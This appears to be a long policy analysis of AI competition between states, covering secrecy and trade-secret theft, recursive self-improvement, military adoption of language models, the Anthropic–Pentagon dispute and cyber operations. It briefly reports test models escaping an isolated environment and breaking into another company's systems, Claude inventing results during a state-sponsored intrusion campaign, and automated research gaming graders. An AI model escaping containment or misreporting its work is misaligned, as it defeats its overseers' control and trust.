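Aschenbrenner draws his historical evidence from nuclear physics. In 1940 Enrico Fermi, after much persuasion, kept secret his measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, then measured graphite incorrectly and had no published result to check against. The German project chose heavy water, which was much harder to get. Secrecy helped by leaving a rival's mistake uncorrected, but it may not have been decisive, because another German physicist soon suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and the army still considered pure graphite too expensive.

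The Soviet atomic bomb project is one test of what happens when secrecy fails. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies made up less than 0.1 percent of the people working on the American bomb but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured Soviet leaders that it wasn't a trick. The Soviet Union tested its copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

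The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying, which would mean that spying saved two or three years and shortened the Soviet lag by a third or more. But he also argues that Soviet scientists could use the stolen material only because they were already so advanced. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the material saved them any time, because they checked it so laboriously, though it certainly reduced their uncertainty. Both historians are judging what would have happened without the spying, but Holloway's view is easier to believe, because checking a design is normally quicker than inventing one.

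Even a two-year difference in when the Soviet Union got the bomb may have mattered a great deal. In 1948 Stalin turned down North Korea's request to support an invasion of the South. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the United States from intervening.

Soviet spying also undermined a control on materials. The Western Allies had bought up much of the world's high-quality uranium ore, which made a uranium bomb slow and expensive for the Soviet Union to build. The stolen plutonium bomb design gave the Soviets a way around the shortage. Stolen AI methods could similarly weaken chip controls by letting a developer do more with the chips it has, so secrecy and export controls support each other.

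A stolen training method loses its value faster than a stolen bomb design, which stays useful for decades if it works. A method stolen in 2024 would have been much less useful by 2026, so a rival would have to keep stealing to get the same benefit.

### Prosecutions for theft

The main American criminal case over AI secrets concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and spring 2023, Ding copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), the files covered technology including Google's own AI chips, networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding meanwhile founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and told investors he could copy and adapt Google's system.

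Police arrested Ding in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would, and the judge found only that Ding had wanted to make money from the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

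The trade secret convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding received a total of one year less a day, with two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. By comparison, an engineer who stole missile-detection technology from a company near Los Angeles received 46 months, according to the US Department of Justice.

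In October 2026 the State Department added sanctions against Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. This will mainly hurt companies that want American money.

Prosecution comes too late to protect the secret. Police arrested Ding 22 months after the copying began, so Google's only real protection during that time was its own security. A long sentence might deter others, but Ding's was short. Prosecutors will also find it hard to prove espionage against people who steal to start a business. And the thieves who end up in court are mainly the careless ones, so we can learn almost nothing from a single conviction about how much states have taken unnoticed.

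Ding's case also suggests that a company can't become a frontier developer with documents alone. He took material on running large clusters, which specialists consider some of the hardest know-how to copy, yet Zhisuan never became one of China's leading AI companies. It would also have needed chips and experienced staff.

### What secrecy costs the leader

When physicists first discussed keeping nuclear research secret in 1939, Niels Bohr objected that secrecy must never enter physics. The practical objection to secrecy is that researchers work faster when they can build on each other's results.

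If one idea in twenty works at scale, five American developers that each search in secret for one that does will run about a hundred experiments in total. If they share results, they need only about twenty and can use the remaining compute for something else. American companies already keep their best methods from each other, but they still learn a good deal when researchers change jobs or talk. A lockdown strict enough to stop China from learning these methods would also stop much of this exchange between American companies.

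Chinese developers could then gain from being more open. DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance have all published important methods. American developers can use these methods too, but publishing them also saves other Chinese companies from repeating the work.

Strict vetting would shut out some good researchers. Secrecy rules also tend to outlast the reasons for them, a point *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* takes from the historian Alex Wellerstein. The paper adds that secrecy can keep outsiders from noticing safety problems.

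None of this shows that openness is always better for the leader. Published methods help followers at least as much as they help the leader, and followers don't have to pay for the failed experiments.

### When secrecy lengthens a lead

A simple model shows when the benefit is greater than the cost. Count progress in years of open research, so that an open leader advances by one unit a year. An open leader's follower copies enough to keep up, and stays d years behind. If the leader turns secretive, its own pace falls to 1 − s, where s is the slowdown. The follower can copy less and moves at pace r. After T years:

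lag = d + (1 − s − r) × T

With a slowdown of 20 percent (s = 0.2), the lag grows by 0.1 years each year if r is 0.7 and shrinks by the same amount if r is 0.9. The table starts from a lag of about seven months (d = 0.6) and shows the lag after five years.

| Follower's pace (r) | Lag if secrecy costs 10% | Lag if secrecy costs 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 0.7 | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
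| 0.8 | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 0.9 | 0.6 years | 0.1 years |

Secrecy therefore helps only against rivals that do weak research of their own. Aschenbrenner's argument that 90 percent is better than nothing assumes that secrecy would stop the leaks and that rivals would then make little progress without copying.

r depends on how much the follower copies and how much of this the leader can prevent through secrecy. If a share c of the follower's progress comes from copying, and secrecy blocks a share b of that copying, the follower's pace falls to 1 − bc times what it was. The lead then grows only if bc is greater than s, the leader's own slowdown. In Gan's illustration, about 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from copying, so a leader slowed by 20 percent would have to block more than a quarter of the copying. If only 30 percent came from copying, the leader would have to block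 more than two-thirds of it, which seems unachievable while rivals can distill its products and download open-weight models.

Even when secrecy works, the formula exaggerates its long-run effect, because a follower that falls further behind has more to copy. If copying speeds up in proportion to the gap, as Gan assumes, and secrecy blocks half of the copying but slows the leader's progress by 20 percent, the lead stops growing at one and a half times its original length, so a seven-month lead would become ten or eleven months. The leader would also make only four years of progress in five years, which is a large loss if it wanted better models for their own sake.

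Nobody has measured s, b or c, but levels 1 to 3 slow research so little that they are probably worth using even if they stop only a few leaks. Strong protection for weights also looks worthwhile, since few researchers need to copy the file. Applying level 5 to all research is much less likely to be worthwhile against China, whose researchers are strong enough to make r high. Level 5 makes more sense for a few insights that rivals are unlikely to find soon and can't work out from the product. It isn't worth slowing research to protect a method that rivals would discover within weeks.

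## Whether AI research done by AI widens a lead

Secrecy can't keep a leader ahead for long if rivals soon discover the same methods themselves. A lead would be much harder to close if it made the leader's research faster. That could happen once AI models do most of the work of building new ones, because the developer with the best model would also have the best means of doing research. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement.

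### How the loop works

To improve a model, researchers think of a change to the training method, write the code, run an experiment, interpret the result and decide what to try next. Changes that work let the developer train a more capable model on the same chips. If the new model does some of these research steps faster or better than the old one, the next improvement comes sooner.

Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, weigh the two effects with a model that economists use for innovation in general. In a simple version, A is the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find:

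growth rate of A = R ÷ A^β

For efficiency (A) to keep growing at a steady rate, research effort (R) must grow as fast as A^β, so each doubling of effort yields 1/β doublings of efficiency.

If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, software that is twice as efficient gets twice as much research out of the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes A^(1 − β). This rate increases over time only if β is below 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. If a doubling of effort raises efficiency 2.4-fold (β = 0.8) and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months. If it raises efficiency only 1.7-fold (β = 1.25), the next two take 14.3 and 17.0 months, so progress slows.

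Cunningham and colleagues put the real figure close to the boundary, because methods and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. But people still do part of the research. In that case, Cunningham and colleagues estimate, progress would accelerate without extra people or chips if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, made research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared.

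The loop would then be too weak to sustain an acceleration, but that conclusion is fragile. If methods are improving tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and effort is still growing threefold, the threshold drops to about 7 percent and the loop is already strong enough. But effort has probably grown faster than that too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

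### What can slow it down

Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up only part of a process. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

If experiments take half of research time and AI does the other half of the work four times as fast, research as a whole goes 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, research would go only twice as fast.

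Nobody knows p, the share of research work that AI speeds up, but a dispute over how much AI helps Anthropic's staff gives two guesses. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the benefit it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagrees, guessing that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. Ten times a fourfold benefit is a fortyfold speed-up, and if that doubles progress, Amdahl's formula gives a p of 0.51. If a fivefold speed-up doubles it, p is 0.63. With work four times as fast, those values give overall speed-ups of 1.6 and 1.9, which differ much less than fortyfold and fivefold do. Both values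 also fit Anthropic's statement in August, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

Someone also has to check the results. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. In an experiment on AI safety, a group of Claude agents closed 97 percent of the gap between a weak and a strong result, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and testing whether a solution transfers takes large experiments.

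Many skills also can't be practised in a laboratory. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automated research would mainly produce models that are better at passing tests. The internet contains plenty of working code, but for most jobs it contains only writing about the job, and records of the work itself will exist only once people use AI to do it. Even in programming, Reed notes, a project's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. Reed admits to guessing what data the companies have. If the guess is right, a faster laboratory can't replace a large number of customers, and leading American developers have both.

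These limits could also make an acceleration temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed. AI might quickly double the program's speed, but it could not then run any faster on that chip.

### Why a constant lag can mean a growing gap

Suppose the loop does speed up. A follower with as many chips goes through the same stages as the leader, only later, so its lag in months need not change. But the gap in capability grows:

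leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If the lag is three months and capability doubles every six months, the leader is 1.4 times ahead. If capability doubles every month, the same three-month lag puts it 8 times ahead. (Capability here has to mean something that can double, such as effective compute.)

A follower with fewer chips would also see its lag grow. The formula used so far, ln k / ln g, assumes that both sides' methods improve at the same rate. But in a fully automated laboratory, research effort depends on chips, so a follower with a seventh of the leader's chips would take seven times as long for each doubling unless it could copy the leader's methods.

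Copying would still help a rival, but it takes time. If distilling a newly released model takes three months, the leader will have advanced by half a doubling in that time at today's assumed pace, or by three doublings at the faster pace.

### How much research AI does now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating behind the estimate. If that 26 percent had taken no time and the rest had gone no faster, research would have gone 1.35 times as fast.

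Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. It attributed the unusually good score of a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. But its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International in late November.

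The October report is better evidence because it rests on measurements, but both accounts could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might be doing a great deal just to keep progress steady. Faster progress wouldn't prove that the loop had started, either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI was still little help with research, and notes that reasoning models appeared around the same time.

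The most direct test of AI's research ability is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave models eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist attacks. Each model proposed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them on one H100 chip for up to 40 hours, and the model interpreted the results. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and the best attempt at each problem served as the standard.

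Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best experts, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Greater efficiency partly relaxes the limit that experiments place on AI research done by AI, because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them.

However, Opus 5.5's final results were only 14 percent better than the experts', and final results have doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The problems also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though four problems are too few to be sure how large the drop is. None of the 540 solutions they classified contained a genuinely new component, but neither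 did any of the experts' solutions, so this may reflect the problems more than any weakness of the models.

Models do worse at deciding what is worth studying. When Anthropic tested models on which of two safety proposals was better, the best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' proposals with what researchers published the following year. The models picked similar broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. Anthropic also showed its models real moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64 percent of the time. When the researcher had made a good choice, the models improved on it only about 20 percent of the time.

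### Models that only the leader can use

Followers can use any model that is on sale, so doing AI research with AI favours a leader most while the leader keeps its best model to itself. Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, but outsiders couldn't buy anything built on a Mythos model until Fable 5 came out in June. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) predicts that this early access will become an important advantage for Anthropic and OpenAI, even over Google, whose engineers reportedly prefer Claude to the company's own coding tools.

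So far, doing AI research with a better private model probably gives only a small advantage. Suppose a private model makes researchers' work four times as fast and the best public model makes it three times as fast. If half of research time is spent waiting for experiments, overall progress is 1.6 times as fast with the private model and 1.5 times as fast with the public one. In three months of private use, the leader would gain about six days. It would gain much more if AI could also run research with little human help and far fewer experiments.

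Private models may also be better because they are bigger. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines whether Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and finds signs that the model was larger than Anthropic's earlier ones. If so, the jump came partly from compute, and progress may return to a slower pace.

Anthropic has voluntarily given up some of its head start. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He also said that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that this training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect may be small partly because smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

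That estimate is about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, not how far ahead Anthropic is. A rival that kept training could gain up to six weeks on Anthropic's next release even if that date hardly changed. Anthropic has said that a pause by one company would mainly change which company leads.

### AI in place of scarce experts

AI systems that do AI research could also help states that are behind catch up. A state with money but few experienced model builders could download open-weight models to do the research. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was 0.59 times as efficient as the best human experts, and Kimi K3 was 0.45 times as efficient. Both reached final results 89 percent as good as the experts'. Few states could hire a similar team, since many of those experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia.

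This would be harder in practice than in the test. Every model relied on Claude Opus 4.8 to write and run the code, so a state that had lost access to closed models would need an open one for that job too. Results from a single chip also don't show whether a state could keep 100,000 of them working together. And as long as models are weak at choosing problems, a state still needs a few dozen experienced people to direct them. AI would replace much of the staff around these experts before it replaced the experts.

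Followers would also be doing their AI research with an older model than the leader's. Opus 5.5 was 3.9 times as efficient as GLM-5.3, a gap equal to about six months of progress at the recent rate.

Whether AI researchers shorten or lengthen a follower's lag depends on what the follower lacks. They need chips to run on, so the more research they do, the more a country's research effort depends on its chips and the less on its people. Suppose the leader has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 72,000 AI researchers, each as productive as a person. The table compares it with two imaginary followers that have equally good models:

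| Follower | Human researchers | AI researchers | Leader's advantage, people only | Leader's advantage, people and AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As many people, about a seventh of the chips | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 |
| Very few people, a twentieth of the chips | 20 | 3,600 | 50 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

Like the follower in the top row, China has enough skilled people to compete with American developers but far fewer chips. Automated research would therefore probably widen the American lead unless China gets many more chips.

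The follower in the bottom row is more like the United Arab Emirates, a rich state that has bought chips but trained few model builders. Automated AI researchers would bring such a state closer to the frontier, but it would still depend on the United States for its chips.

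## Turning models into military advantage

A faster research loop would bring a state better models sooner, but its armed forces gain nothing from a model until they can use it. This requires secure computers, classified data, links to other equipment, testing, rules and trained people.

### From a model to a military capability

Secret military networks have no connection to the internet, so the developer has to supply a copy of the model that runs inside the network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government, gives the fullest public account of how this works. It describes Claude Gov, a version of Claude that the Pentagon had used through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Once a copy is in place, Anthropic can't see what users ask, change the model or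 shut it down. Engineers can't update the model like ordinary software, so they have to replace it completely to provide a better one.

A state that stays ahead by adopting each new model has to test every one. Cloud companies and the Pentagon give the model prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its behaviour with baselines and with people's answers. The supplier also needs a security clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months of vetting, but it doesn't need a new clearance for every model.

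The model then needs current intelligence. Its training data is mostly public text and doesn't include where an enemy's tanks were this morning, so other software has to find the relevant reports, images and intercepted messages and pass them on. The main US system for this is Maven, which the software company Palantir built. Commanders must also decide who checks the model's answers and who may act on them, and users need practice at spotting its mistakes.

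A model that takes actions needs limits on what it can reach. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an environment the company believed was isolated and broken into another company's systems. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, any organisation can practise containing models on its own computers without owning a frontier model, so a state that trails in developing models could be better at containing them than the leader.

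A poor setup can waste most of a good model's value. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an anonymous US official who said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform didn't let the official build agents or connect a model to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, but a twelvefold difference suggests that how a force sets up a model can matter more than whether the model is a few months old.

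The leader's head start in actual use is L + B − A, so it shrinks when the leader adopts models slowly. Suppose the leader's models are seven months ahead (L = 7), but its army takes 12 months to put each one into service (A = 12) and the rival's takes six (B = 6). The rival's soldiers get an equal model only one month after the leader's do.

### Horowitz's theory of how military innovations spread

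Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who argued that commercial ties could make military technology easier to steal, also has a general theory of adoption. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that the spread of an innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much a force must reorganise to adopt it. Money is less of an obstacle if civilian companies already make similar equipment. Reorganising is harder for forces that are long-established, experiment little or define their job narrowly.

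Aircraft carriers require a navy to spend heavily on ships and aircraft and then learn a new way of fighting, and few navies have ever operated large ones. Suicide bombing costs little, but it requires an armed group to change how it recruits and fights. Horowitz found that newer groups adopted it while long-established ones such as the Provisional IRA didn't. An innovation that is expensive but easy to fit into an existing force favours rich powers. A cheap one that requires reorganisation can favour newcomers, and one that is both cheap and easy to adopt spreads so fast that nobody keeps an edge for long.

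In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which made many different weapons and jobs possible. He argues that if military AI stays close to commercial AI, it will spread quickly and first movers will gain little, but if it needs much more specialised work, existing powers could gain a longer-lasting lead.

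Language models seem to fit both descriptions, depending on the use. These ratings are rough:

| Use | Cost | Reorganisation | What the theory predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation, summaries, drafting | Low | Low | Most armed forces soon have it |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Low to moderate | Moderate | States with skilled hackers adopt it quickly |
| Intelligence analysis and targeting | High, because of sensors and secure networks | High | Few states do it well, and the leaders stay ahead for longer |

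Under the theory, the state with the best models won't necessarily be the best at reorganising. The US military is large and old, which should slow it down, but it spends heavily on experiments.

### What the United States has used them for

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to an appeals court order reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the Pentagon began using it that year "in connection with various military operations". By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

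The best-known case is the 2026 war with Iran. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post's sources, reported that Claude was part of Maven, a system that used a vast amount of classified data to suggest targets and rank them in real time. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military says people make the final decisions.

This doesn't show how much Claude helped, because Maven combines many programs, including ones that recognise objects in images, and the Pentagon hasn't published results with and without the language model. A useful comparison would measure how long it takes to get from a first sighting to a decision and how many proposed targets turn out to be wrong. Even if the model does produce lists of targets faster, that helps only if a force has the aircraft and munitions to strike them and the strikes bring it closer to winning.

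### China, Ukraine and Israel

China's armed forces can use open-weight models without asking a developer for permission. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers, some of them from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, had used about 100,000 military dialogue records to adapt an early version of Meta's Llama model for gathering and processing intelligence. The licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it.

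In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had found DeepSeek named in a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year, and Alibaba's Qwen in one. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a support vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they thought would take human planners 48 hours, but nobody outside has checked whether the assessments are any good. Tenders and brochures are better evidence of what the military wants to buy than of what its units can do.

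The most important AI on the battlefield in Ukraine is mostly not large language models. Drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target use small image-recognition programs because they have no room for the chips a large language model needs. Language models have appeared in the cyber part of the war. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software that used a Qwen model to write its commands, and linked it with moderate confidence to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. Russia was able to do this without a frontier developer of its own.

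Israel has used both commercial models and its own. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had risen to nearly 200 times its earlier level within six months of the October 2023 attack. The Guardian and its partners reported the next month that an Israeli intelligence unit was training a model on intercepted Arabic communications. In September 2025 Microsoft cut the unit off from some cloud and AI services after reports that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store mass surveillance data. So a state that depends on a foreign company's services can lose them if the company objects to how the state's army uses them, even if the company's government doesn't object.

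### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A producer state's own forces also depend on companies. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was pressing four leading developers for the same terms.

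Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to decide on lethal force, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. The Pentagon argued that the law already sets the limits, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would either bar it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

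Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The National Security Agency and NASA nevertheless began deploying Mythos in April, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The judge found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

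The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to *Case*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database entry on the lawsuit. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely. The 2–1 ruling stands for now, and the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of the contracts it covers.

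The Pentagon took longer than planned to remove Claude. In March Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, expected to need more than a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products then in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By early September about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish version of a BBC report, reported the end of the Pentagon's use of Claude in early October. The Pentagon had missed its August deadline because Claude was part of several systems, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

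The Pentagon took about seven months to replace one American model with others, even though it already had the data, secure networks and users. That is as long as the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones. A force starting from nothing would presumably need much longer.

It's hard to tell how much the change hurt military operations. Michael said that soldiers using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to play down any harm, and neither published measurements. But their account is plausible, since other American companies sell models of similar quality.

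That also limits how much power a company has over its own government. A developer can refuse to supply its next model, but it can't switch off a copy that already runs on a military network. If it refuses, the military loses only the difference between that model and the next best American one. This loss could be large if one developer were far ahead, or if all of them refused the same use. Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, and it now uses several.

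### Cyber operations

Using models for cyber operations requires less reorganisation than using them for targeting, because models can work directly on computers. A lead of a few months may also matter most in cyber operations, since a software flaw is very useful to an attacker until someone fixes it, and usually much less useful afterwards.

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign it had detected two months earlier. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data, and people stepped in at a few decision points. The group succeeded in a few cases.

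If people did only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same number of operators could run five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was smaller, because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check them. If checking took another tenth of the original effort, they could run 3.3 to 5 times as many. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the group's other tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, so the new element was the volume of work. China got this capability from an American company's commercial service, so leading in models didn't by itself stop a rival from using them.

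In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published measurements of how far the best public models could get in a simulated attack on a company network. Over the 18 months to early 2026, they went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and the number of steps completed rose nearly sixfold. At that rate the number doubles about every seven months, so a follower seven months behind would complete roughly half as many steps.

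A full attempt cost about £65, so an attacker could make a thousand for about £65,000. At the time, no public model completed the attack, and the models were noisy enough for defenders to detect fairly easily. But models improved quickly, and by July even the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed a simulated network attack once.

### Who gains from a short lead in cyber

A simple calculation shows why it matters who gets a new language model first. Suppose one side gets a model that can find certain software flaws, and the other side gets it L months later. Suppose also that defenders need P months from finding a flaw to installing the fix everywhere. If the attacker gets the model first, defenders start L months late and need P months more, so the attacker can use the flaws for L + P months. If defenders get it first, the attacker has only P − L months, or none if P is shorter than L.

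GLM-5.3 was about five months behind Mythos Preview in building exploits, so the table uses L = 5:

| Time to fix and install (P) | Attacker's window if the attacker is first | Attacker's window if defenders are first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 6 months | none |
| 5 months | 10 months | none |
| 12 months | 17 months | 7 months |

A five-month lead is therefore very valuable to defenders who install fixes quickly, but much less so to a hospital or water company that takes a year. Such places, called "trailing-edge organisations" in research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, often run old systems and have few security staff, so attackers benefit from AI before they do. The model also omits that publishing a fix helps attackers work out where the flaw was, which makes these organisations' position worse.

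Defenders have shown that they can use a lead in AI. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about, and developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, AI systems found and fixed flaws in real open-source projects without human help. Companies that monitor clients' networks report that AI has cut incident investigations from hours to minutes.

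Most attacks so far have used outdated systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet rather than secret flaws. Ordinary security work stops these attacks, and a slightly older model is good enough for many of them. A frontier lead therefore adds least where defenders neglect the basics and most against well-defended targets such as military networks, where an attacker needs a flaw that nobody has fixed.

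A government with the leading model also has to choose between fixing a software flaw and keeping it secret for its own spies to use. It usually can't do both, because its rivals run much of the same software and will install the same fix. Fixing flaws first gives the leader no exclusive advantage, but it helps most in countries that depend heavily on computers and install updates quickly. Using the flaws for espionage gives the leader an exclusive advantage but leaves its own hospitals and power companies exposed until someone else finds the flaws and they are fixed.

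### What a rival can match with a similar model

Once a rival has an equally good model, the leader loses its edge in work that needs little else, such as translation, drafting, programming, much of the general planning that staff officers do, and the search for new flaws in common software. Gains made during the head start may last longer. The leader still has any designs it stole, the flaws it fixed in its own software remain fixed, and an intruder who entered a network before a flaw was fixed may still be inside.

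Other gains last because the rival lacks the data that the model processes. Suppose state A intercepts 1,000 hours of enemy radio a day and state B intercepts 200, but each has only enough analysts to listen to 100, so both learn from only 100 hours. If both get the same model and enough chips to process everything, A learns from 1,000 hours and B from 200, which gives A a fivefold advantage without any lead in models. So as models spread to every state, they could widen the military lead of states with more satellites, sensors and chips.

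Data that only one side has works in the same way. By late 2024, a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected about two million hours of video from drone crews, according to Reuters. A state that hasn't fought such a war can't get this footage by downloading a model's weights. However, Ukraine could share it with allies, and it becomes less useful as drones and tactics change.

A shortage of weapons can also cancel out the advantage of a better model. A force that can strike 50 targets a day gains little from a model that lists 500, except perhaps a better choice of 50. Weapons take years to build, so a few months' lead in models does little to change how many a state has.

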